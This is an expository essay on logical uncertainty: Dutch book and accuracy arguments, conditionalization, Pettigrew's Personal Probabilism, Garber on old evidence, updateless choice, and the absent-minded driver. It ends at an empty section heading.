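# Bayesian updating under logical uncertainty and the challenge from dynamic inconsistency

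## Uncertainty about mathematics, updating and dynamic inconsistency

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A person can know a method for calculating pi and still have no idea whether some distant digit is even or odd, because the calculation takes time. Mathematicians are in a similar position when they grow confident of a conjecture they cannot prove. Work on logical uncertainty concerns how a reasoner with limited time and computing power should set its credences (degrees of belief, between 0 and 1) on such questions, how it should revise them as it works things out, and how it should act in the meantime. The subject belongs partly to epistemology and partly to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Both fields bear on a dispute over whether someone who has learned a mathematical fact should always act on it.

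### A coin and a digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows which algorithm a computer is running but is unsure what it will output. The output may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and resolving it requires an observation. Or the computer may be calculating the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, which the observer has not worked out. This is logical uncertainty, which the observer can resolve by thinking, without any new observation of the world. Most practical situations involve both kinds.

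The distinction between logical and empirical uncertainty may not be fundamental. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* argues that both depend on the reasoner's circumstances. A device for seeing through an opaque box would settle the coin toss and a faster computer would settle the digit, but neither would help with the other question. This difference in remedies does not by itself show that the two differ in kind. The argument has some merit, since someone with no shortcut to the digit should price a bet on "even" at fifty cents in the dollar, exactly as with the coin. But the standard mathematics of probability treats the two very differently.

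The usual axioms require that credences lie between 0 and 1, that logical truths get credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" equal the sum of the credences in A and in B when the two exclude each other. A simple consequence concerns implication. If A implies B, then B holds wherever A holds and perhaps in other cases too, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

If A implies B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. Nobody objects to this when A is "it is raining hard" and B is "it is raining". Now let A be "1+1=2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even". If B is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so A cannot hold without B. A therefore implies B, and the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in 1+1=2, which is 1. If B is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and the credence in B must be 0. Any value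 in between violates the rules of probability, including the 0.5 that seemed sensible earlier. Philosophers call this demand for certainty of every logical truth "logical omniscience", and Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

How much the demand covers depends on how one writes the axiom about logical truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports that some authors require credence 1 only for the tautologies of propositional logic, while others require it for all logical truths or all necessary truths. The narrow version does not by itself fix a credence for the digit of pi, but it still requires certainty about tautologies too long for anyone to check. It also loses part of the usual case for the axioms.

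That case rests on the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money in every possibility considered. Agents whose credences violate the axioms are vulnerable to one. Under the narrow version, agents who obey the axioms can be vulnerable too, since nothing stops them from betting against "if b has F, then something has F".

It is less clear whether a Dutch book against mathematical ignorance shows anything. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 in "even" and the digit is even. A bookmaker who has done the calculation can give the reasoner $0.50 in return for a promise of $1 if the digit is even, and make a certain profit of $0.50. The loss was mathematically inevitable, but the reasoner had no way to foresee it, and a bookmaker who had peeked at a coin could make the same profit from a bet on the toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry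 on Dutch books allows that someone with no idea of a statement's logical status seems more reasonable with credence 0.5 in it than with full confidence. It also records the reply that inconsistency is a defect in a set of beliefs whether or not anyone can notice it.

Logical omniscience also causes problems for the Bayesian account of learning. Bayes' theorem can never move a credence away from 0 or 1, so a reasoner who fully satisfied the axioms would have nothing left to learn about pi. Empirical learning is affected too, because weighing evidence e for a hypothesis h requires P(e given h), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Logical Uncertainty* points out that this figure presupposes knowing what the hypothesis implies. A physicist who cannot solve a theory's equations, for example, does not know what the theory predicts. One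 family of remedies, which includes a 1967 proposal by Ian Hacking, requires P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has established that A implies B. A more recent answer is the "logical inductors" of Garrabrant and colleagues, whose credences no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

### Conditionalization and the Lewis-Teller bets

The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing more than E, a reasoner replaces its credence in any claim H with the credence it previously had in H given E:

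P_new(H) = P_old(H given E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E), provided P_old(E) is above 0.

David Lewis devised the best-known argument for following this rule rather than some other, and Paul Teller first reported it in print in 1973. The argument uses a Dutch strategy, which is a Dutch book spread over time. The bookmaker offers some bets before the agent learns anything and others afterwards.

Consider an agent with P(E) = 0.5 and P(H given E) = 0.8. Conditionalization requires it to have credence 0.8 in H after learning E, but the agent plans to have credence 0.6 instead, and the bookmaker knows this. Before the agent learns whether E occurs, the bookmaker sells it two bets. The first costs $0.80 and pays $1 if H is true, with the price refunded if E does not occur. The second costs $0.05 and pays $0.10 if E occurs. If E occurs, the agent's credence in H becomes 0.6, and it willingly sells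 the first bet back for $0.60.

| Transaction | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the bet on H, conditional on E | −$0.80 | $0 (bet off) |
| Agent sells that bet back | +$0.60 | no sale |
| Agent's $0.10 bet on E, bought for $0.05 | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Total | −$0.15 | −$0.05 |

The agent loses money whether or not E is true. The truth of H makes no difference, because by then the agent no longer holds a bet on it. Each price was fair by the agent's credences at the time of the trade. The bookmaker includes the small bet on E because the agent would otherwise break even if E were false. Doubling that bet's stake to $0.20 would make the loss $0.10 whether or not E is true, which is the gap between the two credences, 0.8 − 0.6, multiplied by P(E). If the agent instead planned to raise its credence in H to 0.9 after learning E, the bookmaker would buy the conditional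 bet first and sell it back at the higher price. An agent who plans to conditionalize resells the bet at the $0.80 it paid, and Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that such an agent is safe from any strategy of this sort.

Bas van Fraassen noticed that the bookmaker needs to know the deviation in advance, so the argument tells against *planning* to depart from conditionalization but doesn't apply to someone who departs from it without having planned to. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, gives a case showing that a person can buy bets that are sure to lose money overall without having done anything wrong. Someone with credence 0.6 in a claim buys a $1 bet on it for $0.60, then meets contrary evidence, drops to 0.4, and buys a $1 bet against it for another $0.60. They have paid $1.20 for bets that will return exactly $1. This person has done nothing wrong, since the evidence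 might have pointed the other way and no bookmaker with the same information could have counted on the second sale.

Gallow is mainly concerned with a further condition, that the things the agent might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Without it, even agents who conditionalize can be exploited. For example, suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, each with credence 1/3, and a host will announce either "it is behind door 1 or door 2" or "it is behind door 2 or door 3". Both announcements are true if the prize is behind door 2. An agent who simply conditionalizes on the content of the announcement raises its credence in door 2 to 1/2 whichever one it hears, so a bookmaker can always buy a bet on door 2 from the agent at about $0.33 before the announcement and sell it back at $0.50 afterwards.

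The same reasoning can be tried with a mathematical claim as E, such as "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even". Even and odd form a partition, so Gallow's condition is not a problem here, though it might be for a mathematician who is thinking about prime numbers and cannot list beforehand what she could discover. One of the table's two columns now describes a mathematical impossibility, and the agent does not know which. The strategy therefore guarantees a loss "in every possibility considered" only if the possibilities include everything the reasoner has not yet ruled out. On that reading, the calculations are the same as before.

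### Plans and later choices

The agent in the table pays $0.80 for something it expects to sell for $0.60. This is a special case of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent prefers one plan beforehand and predictably prefers to depart from it later, even though its basic goals seem unchanged.

The everyday form of dynamic inconsistency comes from impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who sincerely intends to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save arrives, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. Economists often model such people as hyperbolic discounters, for whom the value of a reward is inversely proportional to the wait. They value $100 in one week the same as $200 in two weeks, since 100/1 = 200/2. If both dates are a year later, the larger sum is worth nearly twice as much, 200/54 against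 100/53. This advantage shrinks as the dates approach, and once the $100 is less than a week away, they prefer it.

One remedy is precommitment, an arrangement made now that changes or removes the later choice. The saver can join a payroll scheme that diverts part of each month's wages, penalizes withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Some philosophers, including Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, hold that a rational person can often stick to a good plan without such devices, by being resolute.

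Updateless choice goes further than resoluteness because it does not require that anyone ever made the plan. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff according to an earlier credence function, and follows it whatever it later learns. The programmer Wei Dai first proposed the idea. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, describes the agent as behaving as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make.

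In most situations this changes nothing. The expected payoff of a policy is a sum over observations,

P(o₁) × V(a₁ given o₁) + P(o₂) × V(a₂ given o₂) + …,

where a₁ is the action that the policy prescribes after observation o₁, and V is the payoff one would expect from that action having updated on o₁. If each action affects only its own term, the way to make the whole sum as large as possible is to take the best action in each term, and that is just what an agent does who updates first and chooses afterwards. Planning and updating come apart when an action under one observation affects the other terms, as happens when other people can anticipate it.

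abramdemski and JoshuaFox illustrate this with Alice, who threatens to go after Bob if he steals from her. Some invented figures make the conflict visible. Suppose that Bob always steals $50 from people who let such things go, steals from people who retaliate only one time in ten, and that retaliation costs Alice a further $100. A policy of letting it go costs her $50. A policy of retaliating costs her 0.1 × $150, or $15 on average. So the second policy is better, and yet if Bob does steal, carrying it out means spending $100 to no purpose. Alice's goals have not shifted in the meantime and she is not being impatient. She has learned something, and on what she now knows the plan looks bad.

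### The puzzle

It is easy to confuse three questions: what credence to hold after learning a logical fact, what to do at that point, and what plan to adopt beforehand. A reasoner who computes a digit of pi and finds it even will presumably be close to certain that it is even. This does not mean that the reasoner must act on that certainty, since an updateless agent can be just as sure of the digit and still follow a policy it chose before learning it. A good reason to bind oneself to a plan in advance also does not show that following the plan is rational for someone who was never bound.

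DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, develops this last point by treating the earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers with different evidence. On this view, the earlier self should bind the later one to a choice if it can. If the earlier self has only formed an intention, the later self does best, by its own evidence, to ignore that intention. DiGiovanni is even more doubtful about extending updateless choice to logical facts, on the ground that no earlier self existed who could have wanted the commitment. That objection looks weak for a distant digit of pi, because the reasoner clearly existed before calculating the digit. It is stronger for 1+1=2, which hardly anyone can remember not knowing.

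A comment on the post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a case that raises all three questions at once. A program lacks the resources to compute a certain distant digit of pi, and it must write a successor that will have them. If the digit is even, the successor may be asked for $100. If the digit is odd, it earns $10,000 for being willing to pay in the even case. Deciding whether the successor should pay therefore means accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At a credence of 0.5, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, and a program that takes it will write a successor that pays.

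The successor now calculates the digit and finds that it is even. If the payment had depended on a coin toss, an obvious reason to pay would be that the toss could have gone the other way and the plan was good across both outcomes. But the digit could not have been odd. The case in which the plan would have earned $10,000 is a contradiction, like 1+1=3, and the program gave it half its credence only because nobody had yet done the arithmetic. If the argument for keeping to the plan still holds, a reasoner can owe $100 because of a mathematical mistake it no longer makes. If the argument fails, there must be some relevant difference between the digit and an unseen coin, although the two looked exactly alike to the program when it chose.

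## Credences without logical omniscience (1950 to 2020)

Before asking what the successor program should do once it finds that the digit is even, we need an account of what it should believe before and after the calculation. I. J. Good suggested in 1950 that whether a person's credences are coherent, meaning safe from a Dutch book, should depend on what that person knows about logic. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, pointed out that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of probability, even if the computing cost more than the bet could win. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt would end in paradox.

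### Worlds the agent has not ruled out

Ian Hacking offered an answer in the same year. A Dutch book must lose money in every possible world, so whether a set of bets is a Dutch book depends on which worlds count as possible. Bayesians usually count only worlds that obey the laws of logic. Hacking proposed counting every world that is "personally possible" for the agent, by which he meant roughly any world the agent does not know to be false. For someone who has not calculated the digit, it is even in some personally possible worlds, and a bet on "even" wins in those worlds.

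Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, defends this choice of worlds by taking rationality to mean doing the best one can with limited resources and from a limited perspective. The worlds that matter are then the ones that the person has not yet ruled out, whether by looking, by reasoning or by asking someone. The argument starts from much stricter sets of worlds. Calling a choice irrational whenever some alternative was better in the actual world would confuse being rational with being right. Requiring the alternative to be better in every metaphysically possible world, meaning every way that things could really have been, helps only a little. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so in no such world was one of them a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and the other not. But a person who has never heard of the name change cannot exclude that combination,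 and it would be odd to call them irrational for leaving room for it. The same goes for a person who has not reasoned far enough to exclude a world with the usual axioms of arithmetic and only finitely many primes.

His theory requires only that each of these worlds make every claim to which the agent gives a credence either true or false. Unlike Hacking, he does not define the worlds by what the agent knows or believes, and he takes no position on what an impossible world is.

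### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

Hacking's proposal makes room for doubt about a logical truth, but it was mainly about credences at a single time. A problem in the philosophy of science drew attention to what happens when the doubt ends. In 1980 Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot explain how scientists use old evidence. Einstein supported his gravitational field equations in 1915 by showing that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, the slow advance of the point at which the planet comes nearest the sun. Astronomers had established the anomaly more than half a century earlier, so Einstein was already certain of it. Let h be the theory and e the anomaly. If P(e) = 1, then P(e given h) = 1 as well, and Bayes' theorem gives

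P(h given e) = P(h) × P(e given h) / P(e) = P(h).

By this calculation the anomaly could not have made Einstein any more confident, although it evidently did.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber argued that Einstein learned in 1915 that h entails e. An old observation supports a new theory in this way only if the scientist discovers the connection after proposing the theory. If the scientist designed the theory to account for the observation, the initial credence in the theory already reflects the fit. A logically omniscient reasoner could never make such a discovery, so Garber concluded that Glymour's problem comes from the assumption of omniscience.

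A credence in the plain conditional "if h, then e" cannot replace a separate credence in "h entails e" when describing Einstein's discovery. The conditional is false only if h is true and e is false. Einstein was already certain of e, so he gave that combination a credence of 0, and ruling it out would have changed nothing. The conditional is also too weak to express the discovery, because an entailment is a claim about what must be the case, not just what is.

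A proposal that Garber found in several of I. J. Good's papers fails for much the same reason. It says that a reasoner who learns that h entails e should set P(e given h) to 1 and adjust its other credences until they obey the axioms again. If e is old evidence, P(e given h) is already 1, so the rule changes nothing. If e is new evidence, the rule gives hardly any guidance. Suppose P(h) is 0.4 and P(h and e) is 0.3. The reasoner must make the two equal, and can do so by lowering P(h) to 0.3, raising P(h and e) to 0.4, or raising both to 0.6.

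Garber instead gave "h entails e" its own credence and let the reasoner conditionalize on it. The obvious objection is that an entailment, if it holds at all, holds in every possible world, so that a coherent reasoner must give it a credence of 0 or 1. His reply was that Bayesians should stop trying to design a scientific robot with a language for everything. He compared the theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the claims that matter for the problem at hand. The calculator treats "h entails e" as a unit with no inner structure, and its possible states are simply the ways of assigning truth and falsity to the units. To make the sentence behave like an entailment, he added a rule:

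P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e").

This rule requires zero credence that h is true and entails e while e is false. Garber proved that a reasoner can obey the rule and still be unsure of every entailment, except those from a tautology to a contradiction. In a numerical example of how such a reasoner might learn, the reasoner is certain of e, has credence 0.4 in h, and has credence 0.4 that h entails e.

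| | h entails e | h does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

On learning that h entails e, the reasoner discards the right-hand column, and its credence in h becomes 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

With different numbers in the table, the credence in h could have stayed the same or fallen. It rises exactly when the reasoner thinks the entailment is more likely if h is true than if h is false, as it is here (0.3/0.4 is 0.75, while 0.1/0.6 is about 0.17). Garber admitted that he could not say in any illuminating way when a person ought to think so. For example, one would not expect this to hold for an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. His argument therefore shows that a Bayesian can represent Einstein's reasoning, but not that Einstein was right to become more confident.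 The added rule is also weak, since a reasoner would obey it even if "h entails e" meant only "h and e".

He also did not get rid of logical omniscience altogether. The calculator still combines its units with "and", "or" and "not", and the reasoner must be certain of every tautology that results, however long. Ellery Eells made this objection in 1985. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, add that a small vocabulary is the wrong explanation of human ignorance, since people fall short mostly because they lack the time and ability to reason in the vocabulary they have.

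### From eight worlds to three

Pettigrew returns to Hacking's worlds and works out exactly which credences they permit. Each world can be written as a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each claim that is true there and a 0 for each that is false. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, an agent's credences are safe from a Dutch book over a set of worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of those worlds' strings, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the strings. If the worlds are the logically possible ones, the credences in the hull are just those that obey the standard axioms. Pettigrew replaces the logically possible worlds with the personally possible ones and calls the resulting requirement Personal Probabilism.

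His example is an agent with credences in three claims, A, B and C, where C is in fact the claim "A or B". At first the agent hasn't noticed how the claims are connected, so there are eight personally possible worlds. The last column of the table adds a bookmaker to the example. The agent has credence 0.5 in A and 0.4 in C, buys a $1 bet on A from the bookmaker for $0.50, and sells the bookmaker a $1 bet on C for $0.40.

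| World | A | B | C | What rules it out | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | true | learning that A and B are incompatible | −$0.10 |
| w2 | true | true | false | learning that C is "A or B" | +$0.90 |
| w3 | true | false | true | | −$0.10 |
| w4 | true | false | false | learning that C is "A or B" | +$0.90 |
| w5 | false | true | true | | −$1.10 |
| w6 | false | true | false | learning that C is "A or B" | −$0.10 |
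| w7 | false | false | true | learning that C is "A or B" | −$1.10 |
| w8 | false | false | false | | −$0.10 |

While all eight worlds are open, the agent may have any credences between 0 and 1. It may even be less confident of C than of A, as it is here, although A implies C. The bets lose money in six worlds, but the agent could win in w2 or w4 and has no reason yet to exclude those worlds.

The agent then learns that C is "A or B", which leaves w1, w3, w5 and w8. The two bets now lose money in every remaining world, so these credences have become irrational. To see what the agent may believe instead, write c for its credences and work out the weights that would produce them:

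- weight of w1 = c(A) + c(B) − c(C)
- weight of w3 = c(C) − c(B)
- weight of w5 = c(C) − c(A)
- weight of w8 = 1 − c(C)

Because no weight can be negative, the credence in C must be at least as high as the credence in A and the credence in B, and no higher than their sum. Finally, the agent learns that A and B cannot both be true. This rules out w1, so its weight must be 0 and c(C) = c(A) + c(B). This is the ordinary addition rule, which the agent now follows because it has learned the facts that make the rule apply.

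Pettigrew does not himself endorse Dutch book arguments, and he reaches the same requirement with an argument that does not involve money. He scores a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. After the agent learns what C is, credences of 0.5 in A and 0.4 in C score worse in all four remaining worlds than credences of 0.45 in both. In w3, for example, where both are true, the old pair scores 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 and the new pair scores 0.605. The old pair would have scored better in w4, where A is true and C is false (0.41 against 0.505), but the agent has ruled w4 out. A general theorem about scores of this kind picks out the same convex hull as de Finetti's theorem.

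### Two kinds of logical learning

A student may half believe a formula and then hear from a tutor that it is a tautology. The student learns that a claim is true and already had a credence in it. The agent with A, B and C, however, had no credence in the statement that C is "A or B", and learning this fact directly removed four worlds.

Pettigrew argues that a theory of logical learning has to include both. Einstein's discovery requires a separate claim, "h entails e", for the reason already given. But suppose someone has credences in h, e and "h entails e" but does not yet understand the third sentence. To grasp its meaning, they must rule out exactly one combination, in which that sentence and h are true and e is false. None of the three claims is false in that combination alone. They could introduce a new sentence that is, but they would first need to learn what it meant, which raises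 the same difficulty.

The distinction matters because the arguments for conditionalization do not all cover both kinds of learning. When the agent already has a credence in what it learns, four arguments apply:

- By the Lewis-Teller argument, an agent who plans to depart from conditionalization is open to a Dutch strategy.
- Peter M. Brown showed in 1976 that an agent who will face a decision after learning something expects to choose best if it plans to conditionalize.
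- Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that such an agent also expects conditionalization to give it the most accurate credences.
- Ray Briggs and Pettigrew showed in 2018 that if one adds together the accuracy of the earlier and later credences, any other plan does worse in every world than some alternative.

When learning removes worlds directly, the arguments of Brown and of Greaves and Wallace no longer work. Both have the agent calculate an expected value over the eight worlds, which an agent with credences only in A, B and C cannot do because it has no credences in the individual worlds. The Dutch strategy and the argument of Briggs and Pettigrew still work, because they compare results world by world.

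The rule that these two arguments support is called superconditionalization. There must be some set of weights on the worlds that reproduces the agent's present credences, and the credences it plans to have on learning E must come from the same weights, with the worlds outside E discarded and the rest scaled up:

new credence in X = (weight of the worlds in E where X is true) / (weight of all the worlds in E).

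Pettigrew illustrates this with an agent who knows that C is "A or B" and is about to draw up a truth table that will reveal whether A and B are both true. It has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. The equations above give weights of 2/12 for w1, 1/12 for w3, 6/12 for w5 and 3/12 for w8. If the table shows that both claims are true, only w1 remains and all three credences become 1. If it shows that they are not both true, the agent drops w1 and divides the other weights by 10/12:

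| Credence in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the truth table | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| A and B are both true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are not both true | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

The result here is as definite as under ordinary conditionalization because the three credences fix all four weights, but credences often leave the weights open. For example, the agent with eight open worlds might have credence 1/2 in each of A, B and C. If it gives every world a weight of 1/8, learning that C is "A or B" raises its credence in C to 3/4. If it gives w1 and w8 a weight of 1/2 each, its credence in C stays at 1/2. Superconditionalization permits both results. Garber's complaint that Good's rule allowed too many results therefore applies here too, though less severely, because the agent's present credences must still be a weighted average of those it might move to. It therefore cannot plan to become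 more confident of C whatever it learns.

This indeterminacy does not affect the digit of pi. The program has a credence of 0.5 in "the digit is even" before its successor does the calculation, and the successor learns that same claim. All four arguments apply, so the successor should raise its credence from 0.5 to 1 when it learns that the digit is even, just as it would for a coin toss.

### When ignorance is irrational

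Personal Probabilism does not count people as irrational for failing to rule out logical impossibilities, so it may seem to reward those who never think. If rationality required logical omniscience, each theorem a person proved would bring them a little closer to being rational. Personal Probabilism provides no such incentive to prove theorems. Hacking saw this problem and thought that I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information could solve it, and Pettigrew develops the suggestion.

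Good's theorem, published in 1967, concerns someone who must make a choice on Wednesday and can get some information on Tuesday. On Monday they compare two prospects. Without the information they will pick the option a that looks best by their present credences. With it they will learn which member of a partition E₁, E₂, … is true, conditionalize, and pick the option aᵢ that looks best then. Let u(a, w) be the value of option a in world w. The theorem is that

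Σᵢ Σ_{w in Eᵢ} c(w) × u(aᵢ, w) ≥ Σ_w c(w) × u(a, w).

The left side is the expected value of choosing with the information, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without it. Free information therefore never lowers expected value, and it raises it if it might change the choice. Logical information usually takes time and effort to get, so the rule is to reason when the left side exceeds the right by more than that time and effort are worth.

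This gives a sensible answer to Savage's example. Suppose that someone can bet $10 at even odds on a digit of pi being even, bet on its being odd, or decline. At a credence of 0.5, every option has an expected value of $0. If they first calculated the digit, they would be sure to win $10. They ought to do the calculation if it costs less than $10, and they may skip it if it costs $12. Pettigrew adds a version of the theorem in which the gain is in accuracy instead of money, but it requires deciding how much an improvement in accuracy is worth. If the agent's credences do not determine a unique set of weights for the worlds, reasoning is obligatory only when it has the higher expected value under every set of weights consistent with those credences.

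The approach fits ordinary judgments fairly well. It takes almost no effort to see that if neither A nor B is true, then A is not true, and we would criticize a logically competent person for doubting it. A lecturer who has proved De Morgan's laws a hundred times has less excuse for doubting them than a student who has just started learning truth tables. Logical reasoning would take no effort for a being with unlimited computing power and memory, and Pettigrew concludes that such a being would have to be logically omniscient. It would not have to know every empirical fact, because observation would still take effort.

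The theorem has problems as a test of rationality, however. It measures the gain by the agent's own credences, which may be badly wrong. Someone with a credence of 0.999 in a false mathematical claim expects to win $9.98 by betting $10 on it at even odds, so by their own lights checking the claim is worth only two cents. Personal Probabilism allows that credence as long as the person has not ruled the claim out. Comparing the two sums also takes reasoning, which itself requires time and effort, and this is close to the paradox that Savage feared. Finally, the theorem assumes that what the agent would do after one discovery does not affect the payoff if the agent in fact discovers something else, and the bet for $10,000 violates that assumption.

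### Can anyone violate the norm?

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objected to a close relative of this theory. Robbie Williams had proposed replacing the logically possible worlds with "doxastically possible" ones, the worlds that might be actual as far as the agent is concerned. A rational agent then must be certain only of what is true in all of them. Dogramaci could not see how anyone would break this rule. He imagines a student who is certain that he is thinking and doubting and has followed Descartes's proof that he must therefore exist, but remains unsure that he exists. The student has done nothing wrong by Williams's standard, provided that, as far as he is concerned, he might not exist.

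The addition rule has a similar problem. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to rain, a 50% chance to snow and a 75% chance to one or the other. This looks like a mistake if rain and snow exclude each other, but we can always suppose the person thinks it might do both. Dogramaci argues that we lose nothing by reading the person this way, so it will always be more reasonable than calling them irrational.

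Pettigrew thought the objection also threatened Personal Probabilism, and replied that it confuses two claims. There is no logical truth that everybody must be certain of, but it does not follow that each person is free to doubt every logical truth. For example, Pettigrew himself has derived the formula "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" in several proof systems and checked it with truth tables, so he has ruled out the worlds in which it is false and must be certain of it. He could still fail to be certain, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes. The first normally brings about the second, but the connection might malfunction and leave him with a credence of 0.5 in the formula.

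This reply succeeds if there is a fact, independent of a person's credences, about which worlds they have ruled out. Dogramaci had said that a defender of Williams would need such an independent constraint. Pettigrew suggests that a person has ruled out a world if a reliable process, such as a valid deduction, has excluded it, but he does not commit himself to this and leaves the question of how people acquire information to others. Another objection is that it is too demanding to require certainty of whatever is true in all one's personally possible worlds, since one might not realize that it is true in all of them. Pettigrew answers that nobody can rule out worlds without realizing it. The two replies are consistent, but together they allow only a peculiar kind of error, in which a person realizes that they have excluded every way for a claim to be false and is still unsure of it.

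Dogramaci's own solution keeps Hacking's original appeal to knowledge. It requires a person to be certain of a claim if they are in a position to know it and either have considered it or ought to have. Nobody is in a position to know Fermat's Last Theorem without a proof, so doubting it without one is not a failing. The condition about considering comes from Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering one's mind with useless consequences such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". Dogramaci applies it to David Christensen's example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, so she ought to conclude that she is. Christensen had used her case to argue that perfect rationality would include logical omniscience, but on Dogramaci's account it shows only that people should draw the simple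 conclusions that matter to them.

### Counting the steps

Hacking described personal possibility as a "degenerate concept with no closure conditions", meaning that no inference is so simple that an agent must have made it. Someone who knows that A is true and that A implies B may still treat worlds where B is false as possible. Skipper and Bjerring think that this requires too little of agents, because ordinary people have some logical competence even though they are not logically omniscient.

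Skipper and Bjerring show that the obvious repair, allowing only impossible worlds that respect trivial inferences, makes the agent logically omniscient again. Imagine a world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true but "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" is not, although it follows from them. A proof leads from the axioms to that statement by trivial steps, so the world must violate at least one of those steps and is therefore excluded. The same reasoning excludes every other world that departs from logic. Skipper and Bjerring also point to similar results, including one on decision theory in a manuscript by Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo.

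In "Bayesianism for Non-Ideal Agents" (2020), Skipper and Bjerring conclude that a theory should describe logical competence by what a person can come to believe, and place no logical restrictions on what the person believes now. Their theory gives each agent a number n, the number of steps of inference it can carry out. Getting from "A and B" to A takes one step, and an agent with n = 0 can infer nothing. They then prove weakened versions of the usual rules of probability. If the agent can get from A to B in n steps, and has credence x in A, then some course of reasoning of at most n steps will bring its credence in B to at least x. Someone 70% confident of rain may now be less than 70% confident of "rain or snow", but is one step away from correcting this. The agent can also become certain of any tautology it can prove within n steps.

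The drawback is that an impossible world may make A true and B true without making "A and B" true, so the usual ratio P(A and B)/P(B) no longer works as a definition of conditional credence. Skipper and Bjerring instead define it as the weight of the worlds where A and B are both true, divided by the weight of the worlds where B is true. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes which inferences an agent can make, whereas a theory of rationality should specify which ones it ought to make. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, the limit on steps at least removes some obligations. They doubt that a formal theory should impose positive ones, since an agent who drew every conclusion within reach would fill its mind with trivialities. Pettigrew regards their theory and his as complementary,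 since theirs describes how an agent arrives at a logical truth and his describes how it should revise its credences afterwards. Each theory also supplies something the other lacks. The number of steps in a proof gives a rough measure of the effort of finding it, which Good's theorem needs, and the theorem gives a reason to take some of the available steps and leave the rest.

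## Anthropic cases where updating and planning disagree (from 1997)

I. J. Good's theorem about free information can fail when one person faces the same choice several times without knowing it, or when several people in similar positions choose at once. In such cases, someone can make the best available plan, learn something true, update on it correctly, and then want to depart from the plan. Many of the examples are anthropic, meaning that one's existence or position is itself evidence.

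### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, described a driver on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look identical, and the driver knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another, so he can't plan to take only the second. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, and exiting now seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2. He wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he was always certain to reach an exit. Yet if he exits whenever he can, he must be at the first exit, where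 exiting is worth 0, which gives him a reason to continue again.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver's considerations when planning and when at an exit differ but do not conflict. If the driver can randomize, continuing with probability p at each exit is worth 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. On that plan, a driver at an exit has credence 0.6 that it is the first. If he takes his behavior at the other exit as fixed, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan. But if he supposes that any change of mind would apply at both exits, he will want to continue with probability only 1/3. Whether the driver is inconsistent therefore depends on whether he thinks changing his choice at this exit would also change it at the other.

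### Ten people and a charity

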